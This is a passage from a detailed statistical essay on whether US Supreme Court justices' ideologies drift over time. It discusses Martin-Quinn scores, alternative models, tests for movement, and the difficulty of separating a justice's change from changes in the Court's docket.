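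The dynamic model classified 76% of the votes correctly, compared with 74% for a model with fixed positions. Always predicting reversal would have scored 63%, the share of cases in which the Court reversed. Most of the improvement over that baseline comes from estimating roughly where the justices stand, and allowing their positions to move adds only two percentage points.

Even that small gain may overstate the dynamic model's advantage. The percentages come from the same votes used to estimate the positions, and a model with a separate position for every term has far more freedom to fit them. A fairer test would be to estimate the model without some of the votes and measure how well it predicts them.

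However, the percentage of correct predictions is an insensitive measure of drift. If a justice moves from 0.5 to −0.5, the predicted side changes only in cases whose cut points lie between those numbers. In a case with a cut point at 2, her likely vote stays the same. The percentage also averages over 29 justices, some of whom did not move, so evidence about any one justice has to come from that justice's own estimated positions over time. Martin and Quinn call the improvement in prediction modest and defend the dynamic model mainly because it lets researchers test for change.

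Martin and Quinn also compared their fixed-position scores with the justices' career voting percentages in four areas of law. In absolute value, the correlations ranged from 0.86 for civil rights to 0.60 for federalism, compared with 0.63 and 0.33 for Segal-Cover scores in the same two areas. Scores based on votes should match votes better than scores based on editorials, so the comparison is more useful as evidence that a single dimension works reasonably well across such different subjects. A single dimension worked less well for federalism around 1970 and in the 1990s. Those cases may have involved a second dimension of disagreement, though the Court's turnover in 1970 and 1971 could also explain the poorer fit around 1970.

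### Why the model leaves out unanimous cases

When all nine justices vote to reverse, they are all on the same side of the cut point, which could be anywhere beyond the last of them. The vote therefore gives no information about their order or the distances between them. The best-fitting α is then infinitely large, because a larger α always makes nine votes to reverse more probable.

Keeping these cases would also distort the estimates. The prior would pull each extreme α back toward 0, and Martin and Quinn expected this to affect the ideal points. They suspected that justices sometimes vote together to protect the Court's standing, a motive that a model of distances on a line cannot capture.

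Dropping the unanimous cases is reasonable, but it means that a justice's score describes a position only among cases on which the Court disagreed. If the justices came to agree on a class of disputes that had once divided them, those disputes would disappear from the data, and the scores would rest on whatever still divided the Court. The share of contested cases has varied over time. Lei and Rodriguez (2023) report in *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces* that it was especially low in the late 1930s, and they link this to a belief among the justices that the Court's legitimacy depended on unanimity.

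### The public scores and software

The Martin-Quinn scores website offers free files covering the 1937 to 2021 terms. For each justice in each term, they give the average of the draws, the median, the standard deviation and the limits of the 95% credible interval. The site recommends using the average as the score. A separate file gives the estimated position of the Court's median justice and the probability that each justice was the median.

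The site also keeps earlier releases, going back to one that ended with the 1999 term. They are useful because the scores for past terms are not final. The backward pass uses later votes to estimate earlier positions, so a new term's votes can change a sitting justice's estimated position from ten years before, usually by very little. Two researchers who use different releases may therefore report different scores for the same justice and term.

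Anyone can run the model with MCMCpack, a free package for the statistical language R. According to the replication notes for the Martin-Quinn scores, the yearly scores come from this code. The notes warn that results differ slightly from run to run because the method relies on random draws, and that users should check that the draws have stabilized before relying on them. The manual page for one version of the function, MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Dynamic One Dimensional Item Response Theory Model*, lists a default of 20,000 rounds after 1,000 discarded ones, but the replication code that Martin and Quinn supplied used 1.2 million rounds when Imai and colleagues ran it.

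### Faster estimates

That run took just over five days. Imai and colleagues produced similar scores in four seconds. They kept the model but replaced the long series of random draws with a variational algorithm, which searches for a simpler distribution that closely approximates the full answer. To make the problem manageable, the algorithm treats different groups of unknowns, such as the cases and the justices, as independent, but it still links each justice's positions across terms.

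The comparison of the fast and slow methods covered 5,164 cases from the 1937 to 2013 terms, with 45 justices and 697 combinations of justice and term. Within most terms, the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.95. Across all terms, the correlation was 0.93, or 0.96 without Douglas. Douglas had the same evolution variance as everyone else in this comparison, 0.1, and the slow method's estimates for him grew more extreme over his career than the fast method's did. The two methods therefore disagree most about movement where the votes contain the least information.

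The fast method makes it practical to repeat an analysis under many settings, but the margins of error it implies are unreliable and often too small, which is a drawback for measuring drift. Imai and colleagues work around this with a bootstrap. They use the fitted model to generate 100 artificial sets of votes, estimate the scores again from each set, and see how much the scores vary. This still takes only minutes. The package's manual page for *dynIRT* (Imai, Lo and Olmsted) includes a replication of the Martin-Quinn scores as its example.

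Imai and colleagues also tested their algorithm on simulated votes, for which they knew the true positions. The correlation between estimated and true positions was above 0.95 in most simulations, but it fell to about 0.90 when there were few voters and votes, roughly as many as in the Supreme Court's record. Scores for a court of nine therefore contain appreciable error even when votes follow the model exactly, as the simulated votes did and real justices' votes presumably do not.

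### A different prior for movement

A weakness of the random walk is that each term adds Δ to the prior variance, so the range of plausible positions keeps growing over a long career. For a justice with a starting variance of 1 and Δ = 0.1, the variance after thirty terms is 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4, so the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2 before any votes are considered. Douglas's scores are extreme in his last terms, and Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) argue in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* that the growing variance can produce such scores at the end of a justice's career.

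An alternative to the random walk is a Gaussian process, a prior on a justice's whole path that specifies how closely positions in any two terms are correlated. The prior variance is the same in every term, and the correlation between two terms depends only on how far apart they are. With the proposed formula and a length scale of ten terms, the prior correlation is 0.99 between neighbouring terms, 0.52 between terms ten apart and 0.14 between terms twenty apart. Paths are smoother than under a random walk, and a justice who has moved far from the centre is expected to move part of the way back.

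That expectation may not suit judges. If some justices move away from the centre and stay there, a prior that pulls their estimates back would understate their drift, particularly in terms with few cases. Like the random walk, it would also make a sudden change in position look gradual. Chen and colleagues report better results than rival models in simulations and in applications to opinions about the economy and to abortion politics in Congress, but these tests don't show how much the new prior would change the estimates for Supreme Court justices.

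They also argue that a random-walk prior makes it hard to use later observations when estimating an earlier position. This criticism does not apply to Martin and Quinn's procedure, whose backward pass uses later observations to estimate the position in every term.

### When the two ends vote together

In the Martin-Quinn model, the probability of a vote to reverse either rises or falls steadily from left to right. The model therefore fits poorly when the most liberal and most conservative justices vote together against the middle. Such alliances are not rare. Lei and Rodriguez note that in the 2019 term, Neil Gorsuch voted with his fellow conservative Clarence Thomas in over 60% of non-unanimous cases, but also with the liberals Sonia Sotomayor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in about 40%.

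When justices from both ends vote together against the middle, the model can set β close to 0, which treats the vote as unrelated to ideology and discards any information it holds about the justices' positions. If a justice at one end often votes this way, the model may instead place that justice closer to the centre. Lei and Rodriguez think this happened to Felix Frankfurter. Historians often describe him as growing more conservative on the bench, yet the Martin-Quinn scores make him the median justice in the 1953 term.

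They solve this by bending the line into a circle, so that justices who are far apart in one direction can be neighbours in the other. They fitted both models to the 1937 to 2021 terms and compared them using a measure of fit that penalises complexity. The circle did better in most terms, while the line did better mainly during Warren Burger's years as Chief Justice and the first few under Rehnquist.

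An unfolding model handles the same votes without a circle. In *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, Lei and Rodriguez (2023) give each case three positions instead of two, with one for a "yes" vote and one on either side of it for a "no". Suppose the "yes" position is 0 and the "no" positions are −1.5 and 1.5. In the version of their model with the simplest arithmetic, a justice at 0 votes "yes" with probability 0.83, while justices at −2 and 2 each have a probability of 0.02. No choice of α and β in the Martin-Quinn model can reproduce that pattern. The ordinary model is the special case in which one of the "no" positions is far enough away. The dynamic version of their model described the Court's voting better than the Martin-Quinn model at key points in the Court's history.

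These alternatives matter for drift because the shape of the scale affects which justices seem to have moved. On a circle, "more conservative" has no clear meaning for a justice near the point where the two ends meet. In the circular analysis, Lei and Rodriguez found that the two models ranked the justices most differently in the late 1940s, the early 1950s and the late 1960s. From the early 1970s onward, the justices' positions fit within about half the circle, so they could again be ranked from left to right, and the two models' rankings mostly agreed.

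## Deciding which justices have moved

A justice's Martin-Quinn scores vary from term to term even if the justice's views don't, because each score is an estimate. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 may reflect a change in views or estimation error. To tell which, researchers calculate the probability that the justice was more conservative in one term than in another.

### Comparing two terms

The random draws that produce the scores also give the probability that a justice was more conservative in a later term than in an earlier one. Each draw contains a position for the justice in every term. The analyst counts the draws in which the later position is more conservative and divides by the total number of draws. A result near 1 is strong evidence of a move to the right, a result near 0 is strong evidence of a move to the left, and 0.5 favours neither. Analysts commonly call a difference significant when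 the probability is above 0.975 or below 0.025.

Checking whether the credible intervals for the two terms overlap can miss real movement. Suppose a justice scores 1.0 in one term and 0.4 in another, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95% intervals run from 0.51 to 1.49 and from −0.09 to 0.89, so they overlap. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the probability that the later position is the more conservative one is about 0.045. But the random walk links the terms, so errors in nearby terms tend to run in the same direction and partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability falls to 0.008, which is significant.

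The probability concerns only the direction of a move. A tiny move estimated precisely can have a higher probability than a large one estimated poorly, so an analyst also needs to look at the size of the change.

Martin and Quinn used the test on Potter Stewart, comparing 1979 with his first term, 1958. The probability that he was more conservative in 1979 was 0.14, and they concluded that he had not become significantly more liberal. But this also means the probability that he was at least slightly more liberal in 1979 was 0.86, so the result is weak evidence that his position stayed the same.

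### Why first and last terms can mislead

John Marshall Harlan joined the Court in the 1954 term, moved to the right, and then came most of the way back. The probability that he was more conservative in 1964 than in 1954 was 1.00, but the probability that he was more conservative in 1970 than in 1954 was only 0.55. An analyst who compared only the beginning and end of his career would conclude that he had hardly moved.

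Epstein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every term with every other. They display the results as a grid, with the baseline term on the vertical axis and the comparison term on the horizontal. A square is red if the justice was more liberal in the comparison term and blue if more conservative. Sandra Day O'Connor's 25 terms give 300 pairs. In the row for 1985, many of the later terms are bright red, although a plot of her scores looks fairly flat.

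The grids also show when a justice moved. Earl Warren's grid has red only in the rows for his first two terms, because he moved left early and then stayed in place. William Rehnquist was significantly more liberal in every term from 1986 onward than he had been in 1985. Byron White moved right twice, at the start of Warren Burger's time as Chief Justice and again at the start of Rehnquist's. Burger was more liberal in the late 1970s than in the early 1970s, and by the end of his tenure he was more conservative than in the early 1980s.

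### The risk of false findings

With hundreds of comparisons per justice, some will look significant by chance. If a justice never moves and each term's position is estimated separately with the same amount of error, the chance that at least one pair of terms crosses the usual significance threshold is about 63% over ten terms (45 pairs) and about 92% over twenty (190 pairs). The 26 justices in the 2007 study served an average of 21.4 years, which gives roughly 6,500 comparisons in all.

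The Martin-Quinn model is less prone to such errors than this calculation suggests, because it pulls the estimates for neighbouring terms together, which shrinks chance jumps. But it also assumes that every justice moves, typically by 1.41 over twenty terms at the usual setting, so its finding that most long-serving justices moved is less striking than the same finding from a model that assumed stability. It therefore matters that Martin and Quinn still found clear trends for some justices after cutting the variance to a tenth of its usual value.

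A good check would be to simulate votes for justices with fixed positions, run the whole analysis on those votes and count how many of the justices it wrongly identifies as having moved. The 2007 article does not report such a check, so a few scattered red or blue squares are weak evidence that a justice moved. A solid block of them, in which nearly every late term differs from nearly every early term, is much harder to attribute to chance.

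### What the 2007 study found

Epstein and colleagues applied the method to every justice who served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005. They judged each justice from the full grid and described their rule on the project's website.

| Direction | Number | Justices |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | Blackmun, Brennan, Clark, Ginsburg, Kennedy, Marshall, O'Connor, Powell, Rehnquist, Souter, Stevens, Warren |
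| Right | 7 | Black, Burton, Frankfurter, Jackson, Reed, Scalia, White |
| Both ways | 3 | Burger, Douglas, Harlan |
| Stable | 4 | Breyer, Murphy, Stewart, Thomas |

Elsewhere the article says that eleven justices moved left. Twelve must be the right number, because the notes list twelve names and the groups add up to 26 only with twelve. Another of the article's totals is also one too low. It refers to sixteen justices who had changed and since left the Court, but the lists contain seventeen. (Perhaps the team added someone to the left-moving group late and missed two sentences.)

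Rehnquist and Anthony Kennedy both count as moving left, but their careers were very different. Rehnquist's score was 4.22 in 1975, further right than Clarence Thomas's 3.45 in 2004. By his last term, Rehnquist was closer to Kennedy, near the middle of the Court, than to his own earlier position. Kennedy's scores had been flat since the early 1990s.

Three of the four stable justices had fairly short records. Frank Murphy and Stephen Breyer each had fewer than fifteen terms in the data, and Thomas had exactly fifteen. A shorter record covers less time in which a justice could move and contains fewer votes with which to detect movement. Stewart was the only stable justice with a long record, and his probability of 0.14 does not rule out some movement to the left.

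### Verdicts that changed

Martin and Quinn had reached different conclusions about four of these justices in 2002.

| Justice | 2002 verdict | 2007 verdict | Terms missing from the 2002 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Moved right | Stable | 2000 to 2005 |
| Clark | No trend | Moved left | 1949 to 1952 |
| Warren | No trend | Moved left | None |
| Powell | No trend | Moved left | None |

Missing data may explain the change for Tom Clark. The 2002 study began with the 1953 term, so it could not have detected any movement during Clark's first four terms on the Court.

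Thomas's first nine terms were in the 2002 data, but his starting value may have created an apparent trend. Martin and Quinn started him at 2.5, while their model with fixed positions put him at 3.88. If his votes placed him near the higher figure all along, his estimated scores would have had to climb from 2.5 towards it, which would look like a move to the right. Thomas's case suggests that cutting off careers at 1953 and 1999 can lead to overestimates of trending as well as underestimates, although Martin and Quinn wrote that it might cause underestimates but could never cause overestimates.

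The 2002 data covered the whole careers of Warren and Lewis Powell, so missing terms cannot explain those changes. Warren's change probably came from a different standard of judgement. His scores look stable when plotted, and only comparing every pair of terms shows how far his first two differ from the rest. The extra data from before 1953 may also have altered his early scores by helping to estimate the positions of the colleagues he joined that year. Neither article explains Powell's change.

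### Unsettled first terms

Warren's career fits what political scientists call a freshman effect, in which a new justice votes erratically or out of character before settling down. Researchers disagree about how common it is. Timothy Hagle found it in most of the justices he studied, and Sandra Wood and colleagues found it in about half of theirs. Charles Shipan replied that it was not widespread enough to count as a general phenomenon.

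Deciding which justices have moved is hard partly because researchers often compare a justice's first term or two with the average of all later terms. If a justice starts at 1.0 and moves 0.1 to the left every term for twenty terms, her average after the first term is 0. That is one point below where she began, so she seems to have had an unusual first year, even though she moved at the same rate throughout. The comparison can also miss movement entirely, because a justice who starts at 0, moves to 1 in mid-career and finishes at −1 can have a later average close to 0.

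Epstein and colleagues instead compared the first term with each later term separately. By their tenth terms, all but three justices (Brennan, Murphy and Stewart) had become significantly more liberal or more conservative than in their first. But a justice can move without a freshman effect. O'Connor stayed close to her first-term position for about ten terms, then began to move gradually to the left. A freshman effect should look like Warren's record, in which the early terms differ from the later ones, which resemble one another.

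The choice of baseline can also change the result. Kennedy was more liberal by his tenth term than in his first, but the difference faded soon afterwards. If the baseline is instead his second term, 1988, he was still significantly more liberal in 2005. He joined the Court in February 1988, so his first term was a partial one, and his score for it is a poor baseline for his entire career because it is based on fewer cases.

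### How well editorials predict later positions

Epstein and colleagues used the newspaper editorials behind the Segal-Cover scores to predict each justice's Martin-Quinn score in the first term and again in the tenth. The slope barely changed, so nominees whom editors thought more conservative still tended to be more conservative in their tenth term. But predictions for individual justices were much less accurate by then. The typical error, measured by the residual standard error, rose 37%, from 1.021 to 1.402.

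The published coefficients imply that the editorials account for about 53% of the variation in first-term scores and 33% in tenth-term scores. They also imply that the standard deviation of the scores rose from about 1.47 to 1.68. This 14% increase in spread explains only part of the larger error. The rest is consistent with justices moving in directions that the editors could not foresee.

The figures come from 28 justices in the first term and 26 in the tenth, because John Roberts and Samuel Alito had only just joined the Court. With so few justices, a few large movements can account for much of the increase. Even the first-term forecast was off by about one point. For comparison, O'Connor and Thomas were about two and a half points apart in the fixed-position estimates.

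The forecast is most useful to a president for a justice's early years on the Court. Reagan's advisers would have got what they expected from O'Connor if she had retired after ten years, but she stayed for another fifteen. Only seven of the 32 justices appointed between 1937 and 2004 served fewer than ten terms.

### Did O'Connor's drift decide *Grutter*?

A justice can move a long way without changing the outcome of any case. Rehnquist's move to the left probably led him to side with the defendant in two death-penalty cases, *Shafer v. South Carolina* and *Wiggins v. Smith*. The Court decided both 7–2, so the defendants would have won without his vote.

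O'Connor's movement mattered more because she was near the middle of the Court. Epstein and colleagues estimate that she was the median justice in nine of her 25 terms, seven of them in a row. By their estimates, she would probably have voted against the Michigan law school's admissions programme in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) if the case had come as late as 2000, before she crossed the case's cut point. For the 1994 term, when Kennedy was the most likely median, they estimate a 0.32 probability that the Court would have upheld the programme.

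The argument depends on where that cut point lies, which the model estimates from the votes in *Grutter* itself. O'Connor voted to uphold the programme and Kennedy voted against it, so the most likely cut point falls between their positions in that term. O'Connor's position on the liberal side of it in 2003 therefore doesn't independently confirm the account. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that cases with the same pattern of votes get the same estimated cut point, so a tax case that split the justices in the same way would have given the same result. The model estimates how the Court of 1994 would have voted in a case that divided the justices of 2003 in this way, whatever its subject.

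The cut point's exact location between the two justices depends on modelling assumptions, and small differences matter. If the case separates left from right with a β of size 1, a probability of 0.32 puts the median justice of 1994 about 0.47 to the right of the cut point. If the true cut point were 0.3 further right, the probability would be 0.43, and if it were 0.5 further right, the Court would have been slightly more likely than not to uphold the programme.

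O'Connor's earlier opinions on race are mixed. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), she noted that the Court had treated racial diversity as a compelling interest, at least in higher education. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1994 term), she wrote that even the strictest standard of review does not rule out every use of race by government. But in a 1990 dissent, she rejected diversity in broadcasting as a reason for racial preferences. A reader of these opinions could reasonably have expected her to strike down many racial preferences but make an exception for a law school. Her drift may well have decided *Grutter*, but the model's evidence for this is weaker than its single probability suggests.

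Epstein and colleagues' forecast about Kennedy is a fairer test because they made it before he voted. In 2007 they gave him about a 34% chance of upholding a programme like Michigan's, and said the chance would rise if he resumed his move to the left. In 2016 he wrote the opinion upholding the University of Texas's use of race in admissions. Events with a 34% chance happen often, so this one vote does not refute the estimate. We also cannot tell from it whether Kennedy had moved or thought the Texas programme differed from Michigan's.

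### The current justices

Epstein and colleagues also predicted in 2007 that neither Roberts nor Alito was likely to stay on his current course for a decade or longer, but they did not say which way either would move. A table in Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 2010* gives Roberts a 2010 score of 1.407, between Kennedy at 0.587 and Antonin Scalia at 2.145. Thomas was furthest right of the four at 3.335, and their order was the same in 2005.

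Martin and Quinn publish scores through the 2024 term, and the Martin-Quinn Scores website provides the voting data behind that term's estimates, updated in December 2025. Epstein, Martin and Nelson's *Provisional Data Report* covers the 2025 term, using scores that Quinn contributed. A claim that a justice has drifted should be based on comparing scores from a single release.

Of the nine justices who sat in the 2024 term, only Thomas, Roberts, Alito, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan had served the ten terms that the 2007 study required. Neil Gorsuch had served nine, counting the partial term in which he arrived, Brett Kavanaugh seven, Amy Coney Barrett five and Ketanji Brown Jackson three. O'Connor showed no lasting change during her first decade, so it is too early to call Kavanaugh or Barrett stable. It is also early to say that either has drifted, because under the model's usual setting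 the typical movement between a justice's first and fifth terms is √(4 × 0.1) = 0.63 before the model uses any votes.

Recent terms also supply few informative votes. Truscott and Feldman report in *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* that 42% of the Court's opinions were unanimous, down from 50% two terms earlier. In a term with sixty decisions, that would leave about 35 contested cases, fewer than the 40 in the term with the fewest in the 2002 study. Another 9%, or about five out of sixty, split six to three with the Republican appointees on one side. The cut point in those cases falls between the two groups of appointees, so the votes don't show whether Roberts, Kavanaugh or Barrett is furthest left among the six.

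Roberts is a better candidate for a full test because he has twenty terms of scores through 2024. An analyst could compare a block of his early terms with a block of recent ones, which would reduce the influence of any unusual term. The result would bear on the dispute Primus joined in 2017 over whether Roberts had moved left, but would not settle it, because Primus objected that the questions before the Court had moved.

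### State courts and courts abroad

State high courts offer many more judges to study, but judges in different states do not vote on the same cases, so votes alone cannot show whether a liberal judge in Texas is more liberal than a conservative one in Vermont. *Estimating Dynamic Ideal Points for State Supreme Courts* (Windett, Harden and Hall, 2015) combines votes with scores based on campaign contributions. The contributions help place all the judges on one scale, while the votes show how each judge differs from colleagues on the same court.

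The study covers all 52 state high courts (Texas and Oklahoma have two each) from 1995 to 2010 and lets each judge's position change over time. Windett and colleagues found that their measure predicted judges' votes better than existing ones did. That supports using it to describe state judges, but it does not show how many of them drifted. A measure can predict well by placing judges accurately relative to one another even if few of them move, as the small gain from the dynamic model of the Supreme Court illustrates. Sixteen years is also shorter than many Supreme Court careers, so the data would miss some slow changes that appear only in a justice's second decade.

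The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its judges' votes secret, so models based on individual votes cannot track their positions. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single term of at most twelve years, so even a complete record of their votes would cover little more time than the period in which O'Connor appeared stable.

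## Separating a change in the justice from a change in the court or its cases

Every test for drift so far compares a justice's estimated positions in two terms, which makes sense only if the scale stayed the same between them. Votes cannot show whether it did. If all nine justices became more conservative by the same amount, the voting record would look the same as if the justices had stayed where they were and the cases had changed. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs either an assumption or evidence from outside the votes.

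### The shared shift

In the Martin-Quinn model, the chance of a vote to reverse depends only on α + βθ. Add the same number c to every justice's θ, and subtract βc from each case's α:

(α − βc) + β(θ + c) = α + βθ

The two changes cancel, so every vote has the same probability as before. The cut point moves from −α/β to −α/β + c, so the justices and the cases have shifted by the same amount. Because c can take any value and can differ from term to term, an analyst could draw any path for the Court as a whole and fit the votes equally well. Collecting more votes doesn't help to choose among these paths, because the probability of each vote is the same under all of them.

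A hypothetical court has three justices, with Ames at −1, Boyd at 0 and Cole at 1. In the first term they hear cases with α = 0 and β = 1, in which reversal is the conservative result. The table gives each justice's probability of a conservative vote in that term, and in the next term under three explanations of what changed.

| Justice | First term | All three moved right by 0.5 | Cut points moved left by 0.5 | Only Boyd moved right by 0.5 |
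|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Boyd | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cole | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Even a million votes could not distinguish a move by all three justices from a change in the cases. Votes can show that one justice moved relative to the others, as Boyd did relative to Ames and Cole.

### How the model divides a shared shift

Martin and Quinn address the problem with three assumptions. The first is that a justice's position changes gradually, following a random walk. The second is that justices who never served together can be placed on the same scale through colleagues who served with both, as William Brennan did with Earl Warren and later Antonin Scalia. The third is that the case parameters come from the same distribution in every term, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

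The links between justices would be enough to separate a justice's drift from changes in the court or its cases if at least one justice were known to have kept the same position. If Brennan's position never changed, for example, his votes in 1968 and 1986 would fix the scale at both dates. But the model lets his position change, and the 2007 study concluded that it did. Because the linking justices can move, their votes fix the scale only to the extent that the random walk limits their movement.

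Epstein and colleagues write in a note that when a voting record is consistent with all the justices moving equally, the model attributes it to a change in the cut points, not to a Court-wide change in preferences. The priors that Martin and Quinn published don't quite work that way. A shared shift does not change how well the model fits the votes, so only the priors can determine how to divide it, and they can attribute part to the justices and part to the cases.

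Suppose the votes in one term show that all nine justices have moved right by 1 relative to the cases. Let m be the part that the model credits to the justices, which leaves 1 − m for the cases. Each prior imposes a penalty (the negative logarithm of a probability) that grows with the square of the departure:

penalty for moving nine justices = 9 × m² ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 45m²

penalty for moving 70 cases = 70 × (1 − m)² ÷ 2 = 35(1 − m)²

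Seventy is the average number of contested cases per term in the 2002 study, and the second line takes β to have its typical size of 1. The total penalty is smallest when m = 35 ÷ 80, or 0.44, so nearly half the shift goes to the justices straight away. If the shift lasts, their share grows. Moving the justices incurs a penalty once, while unusual cases incur one in every term. With many terms on either side of the change, the cheapest division credits the justices with 70% of the shift in the first term after it, 87% in the second and 95% in the third. (This leaves out the priors on new justices' starting positions, which pull weakly the other way.)

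If the average cut point could vary by term, the priors would assign nearly all of a shared shift to the cases, as the note describes. With one distribution of cut points for all terms, a lasting change in the docket appears mostly as drift by the entire Court.

In the 2007 study, eight of the twelve long-serving justices appointed from 1969 onward moved left and only Scalia moved right. Of the fourteen appointed earlier, six moved right and four moved left. Richard Primus argues that conservative lawyers have been bringing bolder questions to the court since about 1970. That would produce the leftward shift in the later group's scores even if no justice changed views. A real change in those justices' views would also produce it, so the scores fit both explanations.

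### Cases that follow the Court

The justices choose the Supreme Court's cases rather than receiving them at random, so a stable distribution of cases is not a safe assumption. Four votes are enough to accept a case, so a minority can put a subject on the docket, and a justice who expects to lose may vote against hearing a dispute she cares about. As a result, the cases that would best reveal a shift may never appear in the data. Martin and Quinn suggested in 2002 that the votes on which petitions to hear could help show how a minority of the Court sets the agenda.

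Litigants react to the Court too. Epstein and colleagues cite a model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in which plaintiffs go to court when they have roughly an even chance of winning. In that model, a change in the justices' views changes which cases lawyers bring.

Drift can go undetected for the same reason. Suppose all nine justices move right by 0.5, and conservative lawyers respond with bolder claims that move the cut points right by 0.5 too. The votes will look the same as before, so a model that assumes a stable docket will estimate no drift.

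Now suppose that no sitting justice moves, but a new appointment shifts the median from 0 to 0.5, and the lawyers follow the median, so the cut point moves with it. With β = 1, a continuing justice at 0.5 votes conservatively in 69% of cases when the cut point is 0, but in only 50% when it is 0.5. Her score will tend to fall, as will the scores of the other continuing justices. Whenever appointments push the Court to the right, the justices already there should appear to drift left.

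Byron White is an exception, because his two turns to the right, in the early Burger and early Rehnquist years, came when the docket should have made him look more liberal. The first turn may reflect ambitious liberal claims that lawyers had brought under Earl Warren and that were still reaching the Court, but the second is harder to explain away.

Precedent also changes the question before the Court, sometimes with a single decision. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Court struck down the death-penalty laws then in force. White and Potter Stewart were in the majority, and both objected that those laws were applied arbitrarily. States rewrote their laws to meet such objections, and in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) White and Stewart voted to uphold the new ones. Each cast a liberal vote and then a conservative one on the death penalty, but the two votes were on different laws. The Martin-Quinn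 model can allow for this because it gives each case its own cut point, but it has only the votes to estimate how far apart the two cut points should be.

### Rehnquist in 1975 and Thomas in 2004

Rehnquist's estimated position in 1975 (4.22) is further right than Clarence Thomas's in 2004 (3.45), and this comparison is a good test of how far the scale can be relied on. Comparing the two justices during the years they served together, from 1991 until Rehnquist's death in 2005, is straightforward because they voted on the same cases. By 2004 Thomas was clearly the more conservative. Comparing him with the Rehnquist of 1975 also requires the scale to have stayed constant for 29 terms.

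The gap of 0.77, spread over 29 terms, is about 0.027 a term. If the docket moved right by that much each term and the model treated that shift as a change in the justices, the two men would have the same ideological position.

The random walk alone cannot rule out slippage of this size. If nine justices take independent steps with a variance of 0.1, the change in their average has a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ 9) = 0.105 over one term and 0.105 × √29 = 0.57 over 29 terms. The gap between Rehnquist and Thomas is only about 1.4 times the 29-term figure, before accounting for the error in either justice's score. Independence is also a generous assumption, because the justices work together and live through the same events.

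Scores at the far end of the scale are also imprecise, as Douglas's were. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), Rehnquist was the only justice who would have upheld a rule giving servicewomen smaller family benefits than servicemen. His lone dissent shows that he stood to the right of the other justices, but it is weak evidence of how far. Martin and Quinn's fixed-position estimates, which average over whole careers, reverse the order, with Thomas at 3.88 (95% credible interval 3.11 to 4.85) and Rehnquist at 3.00.

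The scores support the conclusion that Rehnquist was the most conservative member of the Court in the mid-1970s and Thomas in 2004, but ranking the two against each other requires evidence that the scores don't contain. Two bolder remarks in the 2007 article also require such evidence: that Frank Murphy, who died in 1949, would have stood between David Souter and Stephen Breyer on the Court of 2005, and that Felix Frankfurter ended his career in 1962 more firmly on the right than Rehnquist ended his.

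### Stevens and the Court that moved

The 2007 study lists John Paul Stevens among the justices who moved left, but he told the journalist Jeffrey Rosen that year that his views had not changed since Gerald Ford appointed him in 1975. He said that nearly every justice appointed since 1971 had been more conservative than the justice they replaced, except possibly Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

His claim about the appointments is well supported. The table compares each justice appointed between 1975 and 1994 with the justice they replaced, using Martin and Quinn's fixed-position estimates.

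| New justice | Estimate | Departing justice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | −0.56 | Douglas | −6.66 |
| O'Connor | 1.33 | Stewart | 0.37 |
| Scalia | 2.45 | Burger | 1.56 |
| Kennedy | 1.35 | Powell | 0.82 |
| Souter | 0.25 | Brennan | −1.62 |
| Thomas | 3.88 | Marshall | −2.02 |
| Ginsburg | −0.18 | White | 0.42 |
| Breyer | −0.16 | Blackmun | −0.04 |

Six of the eight newcomers were more conservative than the justices they replaced, counting Scalia as Burger's replacement in 1986 because Rehnquist took over as Chief Justice. Ginsburg was more liberal than her predecessor, as Stevens acknowledged, and the difference between Breyer and Harry Blackmun is well within the margin of error. That fits Cass Sunstein's argument that the Court's left wing disappeared while Stevens was on the Court.

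Whether Stevens stood still is a separate question. The shared-shift equation lets an analyst hold his score constant by adding whatever he lost each term to every justice's score. The new scale fits the votes equally well, but everyone's path changes. If Stevens's score fell by 2 points while a colleague's fell by 0.5, the colleague now counts as having moved right by 1.5. So for Stevens's account to hold, his new colleagues must have been to his right and also have moved right after they arrived, unless their scores fell as fast as his.

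Anthony Kennedy himself probably changed on at least one subject, the death penalty for juvenile offenders. In 1989 he joined the majority in *Stanford v. Kentucky*, which allowed states to execute people for crimes they committed at sixteen or seventeen. In 2005 he wrote the majority opinion in *Roper v. Simmons*, which forbade such executions.

Stevens's record on capital punishment also suggests that he himself changed. He helped write the controlling opinion in *Gregg* that upheld the death penalty in 1976. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), he wrote that he had come to think the penalty unconstitutional, although he followed precedent and voted to allow the execution method at issue. An analyst who counted only votes would record two conservative ones and miss the change of mind, which can be seen in his opinions without any assumption about the other eight justices. This is only one subject,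 and Stevens may have been much steadier on others.

### Bridging observations

Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University, has tried to anchor the scale with bridging observations, which are judgements on the same question by people who sat at different times or in different institutions. If a justice in 1992 states an opinion on a case from 1973, the analyst can treat the statement as an extra vote in the 1973 case and use it to connect the two periods.

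For example, Rehnquist and White dissented from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), they wrote again that *Roe* was wrong, and Scalia and Thomas, who had not been on the Court in 1973, joined them. All four had then answered the same question, and the 1973 votes help to locate its cut point.

The latent utility behind Thomas's statement is α + βθ, where α and β are the parameters for *Roe* and θ is Thomas's position in the 1991 term. If all the justices and cases of the 1990s shift by c while those of the 1970s stay fixed, the votes of the 1990s remain exactly as probable as before, but the utility behind Thomas's statement changes by βc. His statement therefore makes the fit depend on c, so the data provide information about c.

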